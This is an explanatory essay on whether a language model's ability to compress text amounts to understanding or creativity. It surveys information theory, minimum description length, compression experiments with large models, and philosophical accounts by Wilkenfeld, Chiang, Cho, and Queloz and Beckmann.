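# Does compression explain understanding and creativity in language models? Arguments, and tests of summarising findings

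## What compression, understanding and creativity mean in this argument

People often test whether someone understands a subject by asking for the point of it in a few words. Examiners do this with students, and patients do it with doctors. The test is popular because it takes little effort. *Why We Care About Understanding* (Queloz and Beckmann, 2026) observes that a track record takes a lot of work to assemble and may cover only routine cases, whereas anyone can ask for a summary or an underlying principle at a first meeting.

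A large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT and Claude, learns mostly by predicting text, and predicting text well is mathematically the same task as compressing it into few bits. Some researchers infer that a model which compresses text well enough must understand what the text is about. The mathematician Gregory Chaitin anticipated this view in his dictum "comprehension is compression". Others think that compression is at most a sign of understanding, or that creative work needs something compression cannot supply. How much they disagree depends on what each of them means by "compression", "understanding" and "creativity".

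### Three senses of compression

Data compression means describing data in fewer bits by exploiting its regularities. It is lossless if the receiver can rebuild the original exactly, as with a zip file, and lossy if some of the original cannot be recovered. Conklin's *I am, myself, a lossy compression* gives the example of a phone photo that would take up about 25 megabytes as raw pixels but takes up 3 as a JPEG. Most of the missing data is fine variation in colour that the human eye can barely detect.

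A short theory is a small set of principles from which many facts follow. Kepler's three laws of planetary motion are the standard example. With a theory of the orbits, we can also calculate planetary positions for nights when nobody observed them, whereas unzipping a table of recorded positions only gives back the same table.

A summary is a short text that gives a reader the main content of a longer body of work. Nobody can rebuild a book from its summary, and a good summary of a novel contains no principles. The quality of a summary depends on the reader, since an engineer and a minister need different summaries of the same accident report.

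Much of the dispute comes from switching between these senses. AlphaFold predicts the shapes of proteins extremely well but doesn't give people a theory to reason from. An essay in The Transmitter, a neuroscience magazine, warns that similar tools in neuroscience may deliver "prediction without compression". The essay uses "compression" to mean a short theory that a person can hold in mind, and a system can predict well without providing one. In the data-compression sense, the phrase is close to a contradiction, because any good predictor can be used to compress data.

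"Compression" also has more than one meaning within machine learning. In *Does Compression Imply Generalization?*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026) point out that some researchers look for compression in a network's weights (the numbers adjusted during training), while others look for it in the network's internal representations of its inputs. The two measures can disagree, because a network that has memorised its training examples can still count as highly compressed on the classical measure for representations. Yang and colleagues prove a mathematical link between the two, but only after adding a correction for how much the network depends on the particular examples it saw.

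### How developers build a language model

Developers build a language model in two stages. In the first, pretraining, the model starts with random weights and works through an enormous body of text, divided into tokens (words or pieces of words). At each point it assigns a probability to every possible next token. The training procedure then adjusts the weights to make the token that actually came next slightly more probable in that context. In *Compression and Intelligence*, Greene (2026) describes the hope that regularities the model learns from old text will help it predict new text.

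Post-training covers everything after the prediction stage. Much of it is reinforcement learning, which rewards successful outputs, such as a correct solution to a problem or a program that runs. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), chief science officer at Anthropic, which makes Claude, writes that post-training teaches models to solve science problems, write code and behave as helpful and honest assistants. By contrast, his counterpart at OpenAI, Pachocki (2026), argues in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that other methods mostly harness an intelligence that comes from training a compressor on a very large body of data.

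The distinction between pretraining and post-training matters because the equivalence of prediction and compression applies directly only to pretraining. Post-training changes the goal. In Conklin's account, pretraining keeps whatever information helps predict the next token, and training on human preferences then reorganises the model around producing responses that people like. A chatbot that writes an excellent summary has been through both stages, so we can't attribute its success to compression without further evidence.

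### Surprise in bits

Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, measured information by how surprising an outcome is. If a model gives an outcome probability p, the outcome's surprisal is −log₂ p bits. An outcome that is sure to happen has a surprisal of 0 bits, and each halving of the probability adds 1 bit, so a probability of 1/2 gives 1 bit and a probability of 1/8 gives 3.

The average surprisal of a text is the sum of its tokens' surprisals divided by the number of tokens. Suppose a text has four tokens, and the model gave them probabilities of 1/2, 1/8, 1/4 and 1/4 just before each one appeared. The surprisals are 1, 3, 2 and 2 bits, which add up to 8 bits and average 2. Perplexity is 2 raised to the power of that average, here 4. This means the model's uncertainty was, on average, the same as in a choice among four equally likely tokens.

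Pretraining loss is this average surprise on unseen text, measured before any post-training. Lower is better. Researchers also call it cross-entropy or log-perplexity, and often use natural logarithms, which changes only the unit. The text must be unseen because a model could otherwise score well by memorising it. Cotra and Denain (2026) explain in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that OpenAI, for example, measures its models on a fixed set of code from its own codebase that it keeps out of training.

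A loss figure means little unless you know what the model had to predict, since legal boilerplate is easier to guess than poetry. The choice of tokens also matters. According to the notes *Perplexity of a probability distribution*, a developer can lower perplexity just by changing the vocabulary size. Greene avoids this problem by dividing the total surprisal by the number of bytes in the raw text. On this measure, uncompressed text is 8 bits per byte, whatever tokens the model uses.

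### Why a good predictor is also a compressor

Arithmetic coding, a technique from the 1970s, can store a text in about as many bits as its surprisal. *Synchronizing Probabilities in Model-Driven Lossless Compression* (2026) describes arithmetic coding as the standard way to turn a predictive model into a compressor.

Suppose a model for a three-letter alphabet gives A a probability of 1/2, and B and C 1/4 each. The coder divides the range from 0 to 1 in those proportions, so A gets 0 to 1/2, B gets 1/2 to 3/4, and C gets the rest. To encode the message "AB", the coder keeps A's range, divides it in the same way, and keeps B's part, from 1/4 to 3/8. (A language model would update its probabilities after seeing the A.) In binary, the numbers in that part are exactly the ones that begin 0.010, so the three digits 010 identify the message. Three bits is also the total surprisal, 1 for the A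 and 2 for the B. The receiver runs the same model, divides the ranges in the same way, and reads off A and then B. A more probable text leaves a wider range, which takes fewer digits to identify. Bad predictions add bits, but the receiver still recovers the text exactly.

*Language Modeling Is Compression* (Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues, 2023) gives the general result that, with precise enough arithmetic, the code for a text of any length comes within a bit or two of the text's total surprisal. Training a model to lower its loss therefore trains it to produce smaller files. A compressor can also be used to make predictions. If adding the letter "e" to a text makes the compressed file 3 bits longer, one can read the compressor as giving "e" a probability of 1/8. Delétang and colleagues used this method to make gzip, an ordinary file compressor, fill in the missing parts of photographs. The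 results were mostly noise, roughly as one would expect from a program whose predictions are based on repeated strings.

Language models are very good compressors. Delétang and colleagues used Chinchilla 70B, a Google DeepMind model with 70 billion weights, to compress a gigabyte of Wikipedia to 8.3% of its size; gzip compressed it to 32.3%. The same model, trained almost entirely on text, compressed patches of photographs to less than half their size, while PNG, a format designed for images, compressed them to 58.5%. Greene repeated the text experiment on news articles that appeared a year after the release of the models he used, so memorisation is an unlikely explanation. Qwen3-14B, an openly available model, compressed these articles to 0.60 bits per byte, compared with 3.03 for gzip.

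The discussion above concerns a model that losslessly compresses a file it is given. Conklin, by contrast, describes the model's weights as a lossy compression of the training text, since they reduce tens of terabytes to something on the order of gigabytes. Both descriptions are true of the same model, and an argument can easily switch from one sense of compression to the other.

### Description length

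Those figures leave out the size of the model, which the receiver needs as well as the compressed file. Chinchilla's weights fill 140 gigabytes. When Delétang and colleagues included them, the compressed gigabyte of Wikipedia came to about 140 times its original size.

The minimum description length principle, which the information theorist Jorma Rissanen introduced in 1978, charges for both parts. The description length of some data D under a model M is

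L(M) + L(D|M)

where L(M) is the number of bits needed to state the model, and L(D|M) is the number needed to state the data to someone who already has the model. The model compresses the data if the sum is smaller than the cost of writing the data out.

Grünwald's *A Tutorial Introduction to the Minimum Description Length Principle* uses a string of 10,000 bits that consists of 0001 repeated 2,500 times. A one-line program of 43 characters, or 344 bits at 8 bits per character, prints the string exactly. If ten of the bits were flipped at random, the new string could be described by the same program plus a list of the ten flipped positions. Each position is a number between 1 and 10,000, which takes 14 bits. The program's length, L(M), is then 344 bits and the list's length, L(D|M), is 140 bits. The total is 484 bits (plus some bookkeeping), compared with 10,000 for the raw string. A record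 of 10,000 fair coin tosses almost certainly could not be shortened at all.

The sum penalises models that are too elaborate as well as those that are too crude. A polynomial of degree 19 can pass through any twenty points on a graph, provided no two share a horizontal position. L(D|M) is then practically zero, but the twenty coefficients take many bits to state, and the curve usually predicts a twenty-first point badly because it has fitted the noise. A straight line takes few bits to state but may leave large errors to record. The smallest total and the best predictions both tend to come from a model between these two.

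The size of L(M) for a language model depends on how the model is sent. Greene estimates that if the weights are sent with the file, even the smallest Qwen3 model needs about 2.9 gigabytes of text to compress before it beats a conventional compressor. The sender can avoid sending the weights if both sides start with identical untrained models and train them in step, coding each new batch of text with the model as trained on the earlier batches. The total length of the message is then the area under the training loss curve plus the length of the code for the training program. By this measure, a model has a long description if it learns slowly, and a network with billions of weights can have a short one. Yang and colleagues found some support for this measure in image classifiers, where the extra bits needed during learning closely tracked the gap between performance on training images and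 on new ones, with correlations of 0.9 or higher. They used small standard image sets, so the result may not carry over to language models.

Kolmogorov complexity is an ideal version of description length that allows any computer program as the model. The Kolmogorov complexity of some data is the length of the shortest program that prints the data and then stops. No procedure can compute it for all data, because finding the shortest program means ruling out every shorter one, and no general method can tell whether a program will eventually stop.

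### Understanding and creativity

Philosophers generally begin by separating understanding from knowing facts. Queloz and Beckmann compare a novice driver, who knows the rule "If the temperature gauge is in the red, pull over", with a mechanic, who knows how the radiator cools the fluid circulating through the engine and how a faulty thermostat can block the flow. The driver's rule is true and useful, but the mechanic can also explain why the gauge went up and predict which repair will bring it down. In the literature that Queloz and Beckmann survey, understanding means grasping how the parts of a subject depend on one another, and it shows in explaining, predicting and coping with new cases.

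Mathematics separates knowledge from understanding more cleanly, because a reader can be certain from a proof that a fact is true and still not understand why. Avigad (2026), in *Mathematical Understanding*, notes that mathematicians quite often check a proof line by line and still feel that they have not fully understood it. One of Avigad's examples is the ancient observation that if two numbers are each a sum of two squares, their product is too. For instance, 5 is 2² + 1², 13 is 3² + 2², and their product, 65, is 7² + 4². A few lines of school algebra prove the general claim but leave it mysterious. Another proof treats a² + b² as a measure of the size of the complex number a + bi and shows that multiplying two complex numbers also multiplies their sizes. The claim then follows in one line. Both proofs establish the same fact, so whatever the second one adds is not knowledge of that fact.

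Philosophers disagree about what understanding is. Avigad treats it as a set of abilities. Someone who understands the concept of a group in algebra can state the definition, recognise examples and apply the theorems, and a theory of understanding can ignore whether these abilities belong to a brain, a computer program or a whole research community. Queloz and Beckmann instead locate understanding in an internal model of the subject, which explains why the abilities still work in unfamiliar conditions. On their view, two students with identical exam marks could differ in understanding. If Avigad is right, whether a language model understands a subject depends on which abilities it has. Queloz and Beckmann would treat its performance as evidence about how it works inside.

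Creativity is usually defined as producing something both new and valuable. Novelty alone is easy to produce. A sequence of ten thousand coin tosses has almost certainly never existed before, and it can't be described much more briefly than by listing every toss, but nobody would call it creative. A faithful copy of a beautiful proof is valuable but not new, so it doesn't meet the definition either.

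It also matters to whom an idea is new. A student who finds the complex-number proof unaided has produced something new to her. That is a real achievement and a good sign in a student, but it adds nothing to mathematics because mathematicians already know the proof. With a language model, it can be hard to tell whether a result is new even to the model. No person has read all the text a large model was trained on, so an idea that looks original may be a rewording of something in its training data.

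## The case that compressing well is the same as understanding

Most people in this debate accept that someone who understands a subject can usually describe it briefly. The identity claim goes further and holds that compressing a subject well is the same thing as understanding it, so a better compressor of text understands what the text is about better for that reason alone. The mathematics behind the claim is decades older than language models.

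### From universal prediction to a prize for compressing Wikipedia

In 1964 Ray Solomonoff, an early AI researcher, described a way to predict any sequence of data. Imagine every possible program that makes predictions, and let them all vote on what comes next. A program that is ℓ bits long starts with a weight of 2^−ℓ, so a 10-bit program starts with 1,024 times the weight of a 20-bit one. Programs that gave a high probability to the data so far gain influence, and the others lose it. Delétang and colleagues write the probability that this mixture gives to a sequence x as

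S(x) = Σ 2^−ℓ(q) · q(x)

where the sum runs over all the programs q. The sum is at least as large as any one of its terms, so taking logarithms gives

−log₂ S(x) ≤ −log₂ q(x) + ℓ(q)

The left side is the mixture's total surprisal, which can exceed the surprisal of any single program by at most that program's length. Suppose a program of 5,000 bits predicts planetary positions from Kepler's laws. Over a million observations, Solomonoff's predictor, which isn't given the laws, needs at most 5,000 bits more than a predictor that had them from the start. That is at most 0.005 bits per observation.

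No computer can run the full mixture, for much the same reason that no procedure can compute Kolmogorov complexity. Still, the inequality is the mathematical basis for the claim that compressing well is the same as understanding. In the ideal case, the best predictor is also the best compressor, and it favours short programs that fit the data.

That result concerns only prediction, but Gregory Chaitin tied it to understanding. In *On the intelligibility of the universe and the notions of simplicity, complexity*, Chaitin (2002) treats a scientific theory as a program for calculating observations, and comprehension as explaining many facts from few assumptions. He draws on Leibniz, who noticed in 1686 that any set of events fits some rule if the rule can be as complicated as we like. A "law" as long as the list of events it covers therefore explains nothing. Chaitin accepts theories that are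 slow to use, since simple laws can require enormous calculations to yield a prediction. He also thinks comprehension has limits, because some mathematical facts follow from nothing simpler than themselves.

Chaitin had in mind short theories like those in physics, but the computer scientist Marcus Hutter applied the idea to ordinary text. Hutter had already combined Solomonoff's predictor with a rule for choosing actions to define AIXI, a theoretical ideal agent. In 2006 he proposed a prize for compressing an extract from Wikipedia. Fraser (2026), in *The Hutter Prize*, puts the original fund at 50,000 euros. The fund has been 500,000 euros since 2020, and the file is now a gigabyte long. Bowery (2020), in *Hutter Prize Goes Big*, estimates that this is about as much as a person can read in a lifetime.

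The prize is based on the idea that knowledge helps a program compress text. A program that encodes the fact that Paris is in France can use fewer bits for a sentence that mentions both. The Hutter Prize's page *500'000€ Prize for Compressing Human Knowledge* defends using file size as the measure: "While intelligence is a slippery concept, file sizes are hard numbers." An entrant who beats the record by some percentage wins that percentage of the fund. The record is about 110 megabytes, or 11% of the original, and the organisers have paid out 29,945 euros in total.

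The rules count the size of the decompression program as well as the compressed file, so entrants gain nothing by hiding the text inside the program. They also limit entries to roughly one processor core and 10 gigabytes of memory. The pseudonymous essayist Gwern considers the contest impeccable in theory but "marooned on the wrong side of the scaling laws". Large models do best with far more data and computing power than the rules allow, and the prize has had little influence on how developers build them.

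### Predicting text by modelling the world

Most AI researchers now know the claim in the form given by Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI and for years its chief scientist. He explained his reasoning to Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, the day after the release of GPT-4 in March 2023. In Thompson's transcript, *OpenAI Chief Scientist Dr Ilya Sutskever* (2023), Sutskever recalls that OpenAI started with two big ideas, one of which was learning from unlabelled data through compression. He says that if you compress data really well, "you must extract all the hidden secrets which exist in it". Pachocki, who later became OpenAI's chief scientist, also describes models as compressors.

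Sutskever's best-known example is a detective novel with a complicated plot and many characters and clues. On the last page, the detective gathers everyone and is about to name the criminal. Word frequencies and grammar can narrow the next word to a name, but predicting the right name requires understanding the clues, the lies and the motives. Sutskever concludes that as predictions of such words improve, so does understanding of the text.

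Sutskever calls text a "projection" of the world, meaning that facts about things and people leave traces in what people write. For example, he says neural networks that had only processed text could still report that red is more similar to orange than to blue. In a 2023 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he accepts that next-word prediction is statistics, but says that compressing those statistics requires understanding what in the world produces them.

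The argument has five premises:

1. Predicting text well and compressing it well are the same task.
2. The regularities in text come from the world, including the people who write.
3. The cheapest way to predict varied text is to model the world behind it. **This premise carries the weight.**
4. Training pushes a model of limited size towards the cheapest way of predicting.
5. A model of the world that also works for new cases is an understanding of the world.

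A language model that predicts varied text well enough would then understand what the text is about. The equivalence of prediction and compression is a mathematical result, and hardly anyone denies that text reflects the world. Whether a working model of the world amounts to understanding is partly a matter of definition. The claim that modelling the world is the most efficient way to predict text is the one that could turn out to be false. It is also the one that rules out easy counterexamples such as zip compression, which only exploits repeated strings.

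A calendar shows why the claim is plausible. Suppose a text gives the weekdays of many different dates. The Gregorian calendar repeats every 400 years, or 146,097 days, and each weekday takes about 2.8 bits to store, so a full table would take roughly 51 kilobytes. A program that calculates the weekday from the date needs only a few hundred bytes. The program saves space only if the text mentions enough different dates, since a list of just a dozen would be shorter than the program. The post *The Slogan Strikes Again* (2026) similarly argues that a large enough model could memorise its training text, but current models are too small to do so and have to learn structure.

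OpenAI had some early evidence for this. Before GPT-1, its researchers trained a small network to predict the next character in Amazon reviews. Sutskever reports that one of the network's neurons came to track whether a review was positive or negative, although nobody had labelled the reviews. Sentiment is a real, though very simple, fact about what the reviewer thought, and training favoured representing it because it helps to predict the reviewer's next words.

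The detective story also exposes a weakness in the argument, because solving the crime saves very few bits. With ten equally likely suspects, the criminal's name takes log₂ 10, or about 3.3 bits, to encode. A novel of 80,000 words takes up about 450,000 bytes, and at the 0.60 bits per byte that Greene measured for news articles, it would compress to about 270,000 bits. Solving the mystery would shorten the compressed file by about one part in 80,000, or somewhat more if the detective's explanation also becomes easier to predict. A model could therefore compress novels extremely well without ever solving a murder. Defenders of the claim have to argue that understanding lies in the last small improvements in compression, which barely change the overall score.

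A commenter on *The Slogan Strikes Again* points out that language models already beat the best humans at guessing the next word, yet thinks humans are still much more generally intelligent. If compressing text were the same as understanding it, the models should already understand text better than we do. A defender can reply that people also compress sights, sounds and the results of their own actions, so a test on text alone measures only part of what they have learned. That is fair, but it means a compression score on text can't by itself rank a person against a model.

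### What the compression experiments measured

In 2023, Delétang and colleagues tested how well language models compress different kinds of data. They took a gigabyte each of Wikipedia text, greyscale image patches and recorded speech, and cut everything into pieces of 2,048 bytes because the models could handle only short inputs. They compressed each piece by arithmetic coding, using the models' predictions.

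Chinchilla 70B's result on speech was as odd as its results on text and images, which drew more attention. Its developers had trained it on websites, books and code, yet it shrank speech recordings to 21.0% of their original size, while FLAC, a format designed for audio, shrank them to 30.3%. (The abstract gives 16.4% for Chinchilla, which doesn't match the results table.) Delétang and colleagues attribute the result to in-context learning, meaning that the model picks up the regularities of a sequence from the part it has already processed.

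This impressive result doesn't support the premise about modelling the world. Chinchilla had almost certainly never processed speech recordings, so it is unlikely to have modelled voices or what the speakers were talking about, and local patterns in the numbers were enough for it to beat a specialised format.

Chinchilla loses its lead once the compressed file has to include its weights. Delétang and colleagues also trained tiny networks on 100 megabytes of Wikipedia. One with 3.2 million weights compressed the one-gigabyte Wikipedia test file to 17.7% of its original size, counting the weights, although a tenth of that file was its training text. It beat gzip and the stronger compressor LZMA2 (used in 7-Zip), which reached 23.0%. But the network was specialised to Wikipedia, and it more than doubled the size of the images and the speech.

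The survey *Information Compression in the AI Era* (2024) notes that researchers disagree about whether to count a model's weights as part of the compressed size. One argument for leaving them out, made in *Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly* (2024), is that their size becomes negligible when the same model compresses an enormous amount of data. When compression is used to judge understanding, the main danger in leaving them out is that a model may score well by memorising text, and testing it on text newer than the model addresses this more directly than counting the weights. *Know Your Limits* (2025) describes language models as by far the most effective compressors of language, and SyFI Lab's *Meet LLMc* (2025) presents a working tool that produces smaller files than ZIP and LZMA but runs more slowly.

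Li, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding is Compression*, reasoned that if understanding produces compression, a model that understands a kind of data better should compress it further. They therefore matched models to the data. For images, they used Image GPT, which predicts pixels one at a time. For speech, they turned recordings into strings of characters and gave LLaMA3-8B, an openly available language model, extra training on 64 megabytes of them. They also gave the same model extra training on medical abstracts and on legal texts. As before, an arithmetic coder then used the models' predictions to compress the data.

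The compression ratios here are the original size divided by the compressed size, so higher is better. On one set of photographs, the LMCompress system reached 6.32, compared with 2.93 for JPEG-XL, the best conventional format. On speech it reached 6.07, compared with 4.45 for LLaMA3-8B without the extra training and 3.23 for FLAC. The training carried over to a second collection of speech, where the ratio rose from 4.02 to 6.22. On the medical and legal texts, LMCompress almost tripled the ratios of the best conventional compressors, and the extra training accounted for gains of 8.5% on medicine and 38.4% on law.

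Some of these comparisons are loose. Li and colleagues ran LMCompress on a sample of 197 images but copied the scores of the conventional formats from another paper, and none of the ratios include the size of the model. They are also wrong to write that their approach shatters the upper bound set by Shannon entropy. Entropy limits the average length of every lossless code, and a better model only gets closer to that limit.

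The larger problem is that Li and colleagues never measured understanding separately. They assumed that a model trained on speech understands speech better, and then measured file sizes. Their speech model learned regularities in strings that encode sound waves, but the test doesn't show whether it could report any word a speaker said. The experiment supports the claim that familiarity with a kind of data improves compression. Showing that compression is understanding would require an independent test of understanding whose results closely match how well models compress. The journal version has a more modest title, *Lossless data compression by large models* (2025).

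### Writing the shortest program

In all of these experiments, the regularities stay hidden in the model's weights. In *The Kolmogorov Test*, Yoran, Zheng and colleagues (2025) asked models to state the regularities by writing the shortest program that prints a given sequence of numbers. This is much closer to Chaitin's idea of comprehension, since the program is an explicit theory of the data.

Some sequences were real data from speech recordings, Wikipedia and human DNA, and these were 128 bytes long in the main experiment. Others came from a generator that combined simple operations, such as counting upwards, repeating, reversing and interleaving. The table gives the percentage of programs that printed the right sequence. Yoran and colleagues trained the model SeqCoder-8B on a million pairs of generated sequences and programs.

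| Data | Llama 3.1 405B | GPT-4o | SeqCoder-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speech, 16-bit | 35.6 | 69.5 | under 0.1 |
| Speech, 8-bit | 15.0 | 36.4 | 0.1 |
| Speech, main sound features only | 29.6 | 83.8 | 0.1 |
| DNA | 24.8 | 50.3 | 0.0 |
| Wikipedia text | 6.5 | 54.2 | 0.0 |
| Generated sequences | 33.3 | 44.7 | 92.5 |

GPT-4o's respectable scores on real data overstate its ability to compress. Yoran and colleagues examined a sample of correct programs from GPT-4o and Llama and found that, on real data, more than 95% wrote out the input again in some form, which compresses nothing. GPT-4o's correct programs for Wikipedia text were on average almost twice as long as the gzipped text. On the generated sequences, only 20% of the sampled programs copied the input, so the models did find some patterns there. SeqCoder found far more, with programs a little over half the length of the gzipped sequences,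 but what it had learned was useless on real data.

The failures on real data are weak evidence, because a 128-byte snippet of speech may not have a short program, and even a good program's own length counts toward the compressed size. The generated sequences are a fairer test because each came from a known program. GPT-4o and Llama failed on more than half of these. Both models date from 2024, so their scores may not reflect what current models could do. The scores still show that a model can compress extremely well through its predictions but poorly when it has to write the regularity down, so anyone who equates understanding with compression has to specify which kind they mean.

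### A definition for human understanding

Sutskever argues that good compression implies understanding. For the two to be the same, whoever understands something must also have compressed it. The philosopher Daniel Wilkenfeld defends this second claim for people in *Understanding as Compression* (2018). He begins by comparing himself with his logic students. A student who has just crammed for an exam might be able to recite a derivation of 20 or 30 steps that Wilkenfeld has never memorised, but Wilkenfeld can rebuild it from a few basic facts, rules and hunches about what to try. He thinks this ability is what understanding consists in, not merely a result of it.

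His definition is comparative. One person understands something better than another, in a given context, to the extent that she has an accurate representation of it with a short description length, and a process that generates from it a larger amount of information useful in that context. That information has to include some sense of which information is relevant. For example, knowing the fonts in a logic textbook doesn't help a student who is being assessed on logic, because fonts are irrelevant to that assessment.

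Wilkenfeld describes a fellow graduate student who memorised an entire proof that a certain system of logic is sound (that it never proves anything that doesn't follow). If the student had forgotten even one trivial step, he would have been lost. An experienced logician stores less than he did and can produce more, because she remembers the rules of the system and the plan of the proof, and works out the steps when she needs them.

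An obvious objection is that this view rewards mere brevity. Queloz and Beckmann imagine a stenographer who copies the astronomer Tycho Brahe's records of the planets into shorthand. The book gets much shorter, but nobody learns anything about the heavens. Wilkenfeld discusses a similar case, in which someone notices a run of similar symbols in a proof, remembers a quick rule for the run, and memorises the rest by rote. He agrees that this adds no understanding. He answers that compression counts only if it would help a person reconstruct the information, and that people don't store proofs this way, although a computer might.

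Other critics suggested that compression adds nothing to the definition that usefulness doesn't already cover. Wilkenfeld replies that understanding has to generate new information. It would be odd to say that someone who can derive one new consequence of a mathematical theory understands it as well as someone who can produce whole new proofs from the same starting point. He argues that once we care how much a person can get out of what she has stored, we already care about compression. On this reading, brevity matters only in proportion to what the person can produce.

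This deals with most of the stenographer's case, since shorthand gives back only the positions that Brahe recorded. But under the definition, producing the same information from a shorter description also counts towards understanding, so a reader who has memorised the shorthand seems to understand slightly more than one who has memorised the full catalogue. Wilkenfeld accepts a similar result elsewhere, for 22 data points scattered around a simple curve. He concedes that if we want to understand only those points, a tenth-degree polynomial gives more understanding than the simple curve together with a list of 22 errors. The simple curve does better only when we also care about how the points fit into the wider world.

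Defenders of language models can't adopt this account unchanged, because Wilkenfeld treats understanding as a cognitive state of persons. He answers the objection about brevity by appealing to what a human mind can store and use. On his view, a scientist who only knows which button starts a predictive program doesn't understand much, however good the predictions are. He says little about whether the program itself could understand.

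### The blurry JPEG

The writer Ted Chiang drew the opposite lesson from compression. In a 2023 essay in The New Yorker, he compared ChatGPT to a blurry JPEG of the web. A JPEG keeps the general look of a picture and fills in the lost detail with guesses. Chiang argued that a chatbot does the same with text, and that readers mistake its guesses for comprehension because they are written in fluent sentences. On his account, false statements are compression artefacts, like the smudges around edges in a bad photo. Sutskever mentioned the essay to Huang as a sign that people had begun to notice that GPT models compress their training data.

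In *Are JPEG and LM similar to each other?*, the machine-learning researcher Kyunghyun Cho accepts the comparison but disputes what follows from it. Cho treats the training text as one probability distribution and the trained model as a compressed description of it. The compression is lossy whenever the two distributions differ. The model may either give too little probability to text that was common in training or give some probability to text that never appeared there. People usually call the second case hallucination, and for a photograph it is a defect, since nobody wants a JPEG to show objects that weren't in the scene.

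Cho argues that lossy compression also makes it possible for a language model to generalise. A perfect copy of the training distribution would give every new sentence a probability of zero, so the model could never write anything new. It couldn't compress new text either, because an outcome with zero probability has infinite surprisal. A model can therefore compress fresh news articles losslessly only if it is a lossy copy of its training text.

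Cho's reply refutes the simple version of the objection, that losing information rules out understanding, but it doesn't show that the model understands anything. The model spreads probability over both a true sentence that nobody has written before and a false one that sounds equally plausible, and lossiness alone doesn't favour the true one. Cho himself thinks the real question is which ingredients of training lead to generalisation that people find desirable, and how.

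## The case that a good summary is a sign of understanding

Queloz and Beckmann agree with Sutskever that understanding and compression go together, but they deny that the two are the same. On their account, understanding comes first. Someone who understands a subject can predict it, and she doesn't have to store what she can predict, so her description of the subject gets shorter. They call compression the "representational shadow" of comprehension, whereas Wilkenfeld defines understanding as compression. On their view, compression is good evidence of understanding, but something quite different could produce the same compression.

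### From a mental model to a shorter description

In this account, understanding a subject means having a mental model of it. The idea goes back to the psychologist Kenneth Craik, who in 1943 described an internal representation whose parts are related in much the same way as the parts of the thing it represents. The model must be useful for predicting and compressing data about the subject. Understanding is deeper if the model is simpler or more accurate, or if it applies to a wider range of data.

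One of Queloz and Beckmann's examples is a daily weather report with one letter per hour, R for rain and D for dry. Sent letter by letter, it takes 24 bits. Now suppose you discover that a cold front always brings six hours of rain. Knowing this lets you report a day with one front and no other rain by sending only the hour when the rain starts, which takes less than 5 bits.

The main example is astronomy. Tycho Brahe recorded the positions of the planets with unprecedented precision but couldn't predict where they would go next. Kepler found that each planet moves in an ellipse with the Sun at one focus, that the line from the Sun to the planet sweeps out equal areas in equal times, and that more distant planets take longer to orbit the Sun. A few numbers per planet, such as the size and elongation of its ellipse, could then replace a thick book of positions. Newton's laws explained why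 Kepler's hold, and they also covered moons, comets and tides. If the data include all of these, Newton's laws give the shorter total description, because with Kepler's laws the tides would still have to be recorded in full.

### The structure of what?

The stenographer who rewrites Brahe's records in shorthand also has to notice patterns, such as recurring terms, so Queloz and Beckmann don't regard her work as completely unrelated to understanding. But these are patterns in the notation. Her method would shorten another book in the same notation, but unlike Kepler's laws, it wouldn't help anyone predict where Venus will be next month. Kepler and the stenographer compressed the same tables, so we need to ask of any compressor what it has found "the structure of".

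One can answer the objection that a zip program compresses text without understanding it by asking what structure the program has found. The program makes limited predictions about which strings and symbols will recur, which is why gzip could fill in parts of photographs, though noisily. It had found structure in strings of bytes but none in what the data were about.

This reply makes the account hard to refute, because any supposed case of compression without understanding becomes a case of understanding something else, such as a notation. It also means that a compression score can never establish whether a system understands its subject, since the score doesn't show which structure produced it.

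*A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (Freeborn, 2026) compares two versions of a small neural network, using some of Brahe's observations of Mars. Both take a date and give a position in the sky. One fits a curve to each of the two coordinates. It reproduces Brahe's positions, including the loops in which Mars seems to move backwards, but it contains nothing about an orbit. The other adjusts a few properties of an ellipse around the Sun, which fixed geometry converts into positions in the sky. Its fitted ellipse has an eccentricity (a measure of how far the ellipse departs from a circle) of 0.096, compared with the modern value of 0.093, and its period is correct at about 687 days. Freeborn built the ellipse and the equal-areas rule into this network, so it didn't rediscover Kepler's laws. But the comparison shows that two systems can fit the same observations when only one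 of them represents the shape of the orbit.

A network can also switch from one kind of structure to another during training. Freeborn trained a small transformer, the type of network behind language models, to add two whole numbers and give the remainder after division by 113, so that 110 + 5 gives 2. The training data covered 60% of the 12,769 possible pairs. The network soon got nearly all of these right but still failed on the others, as expected if it had memorised a table. Much later, its accuracy on the unseen pairs rose sharply to nearly 100%. Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, report that such jumps typically come with a drop in the network's complexity, on measures such as description length, which fits the idea that a rule has replaced the table. Freeborn's training procedure also penalised large weights, and without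 that pressure towards simplicity the network goes on memorising.

A large language model may capture structure in the world for some tasks and not for others. Beckmann and Queloz describe a pattern of activity in Claude 3 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from 2024, that responds to the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and in images. When researchers amplified the pattern strongly, the model claimed to be the bridge, so the pattern influences what the model writes and doesn't just accompany mentions of the bridge. Here the model seems to have captured structure in the world. But Freeborn cites research in which language models did arithmetic with rules of thumb that worked for many sums but didn't amount to a general method. He calls this kind of real but patchy understanding "fractured".

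A shorter theory isn't necessarily more useful, even if it captures real structure. The usual notation for simple logic has five symbols, for "and", "or", "not", "if … then" and "if and only if". In 1913 Henry Sheffer showed that a single symbol can replace them all. The Sheffer stroke, A ↑ B, means that A and B are not both true. "Not A" becomes A ↑ A, and "A or B" becomes (A ↑ A) ↑ (B ↑ B). Four years later Jean Nicod derived all of this logic from one axiom written with the stroke. But almost everything people write with the stroke is longer than in the usual notation. Queloz and Beckmann's version of "A if and only if B" has eleven strokes, and even the more compact (A ↑ B) ↑ ((A ↑ A) ↑ (B ↑ B)) has five. For everyday reasoning, the stroke reduces L(M) but increases L(D|M) by more, so the total description gets longer.

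For someone who studies logic itself, however, the fact that one symbol is enough is a real discovery. How much a compression helps us understand therefore depends on what we are trying to understand. In *Unification and the Myth of Purely Reductive Understanding*, Shaffer (2020) makes a related criticism, arguing that two well-known theories that treat explanation as unification wrongly assume that reduction secures understanding.

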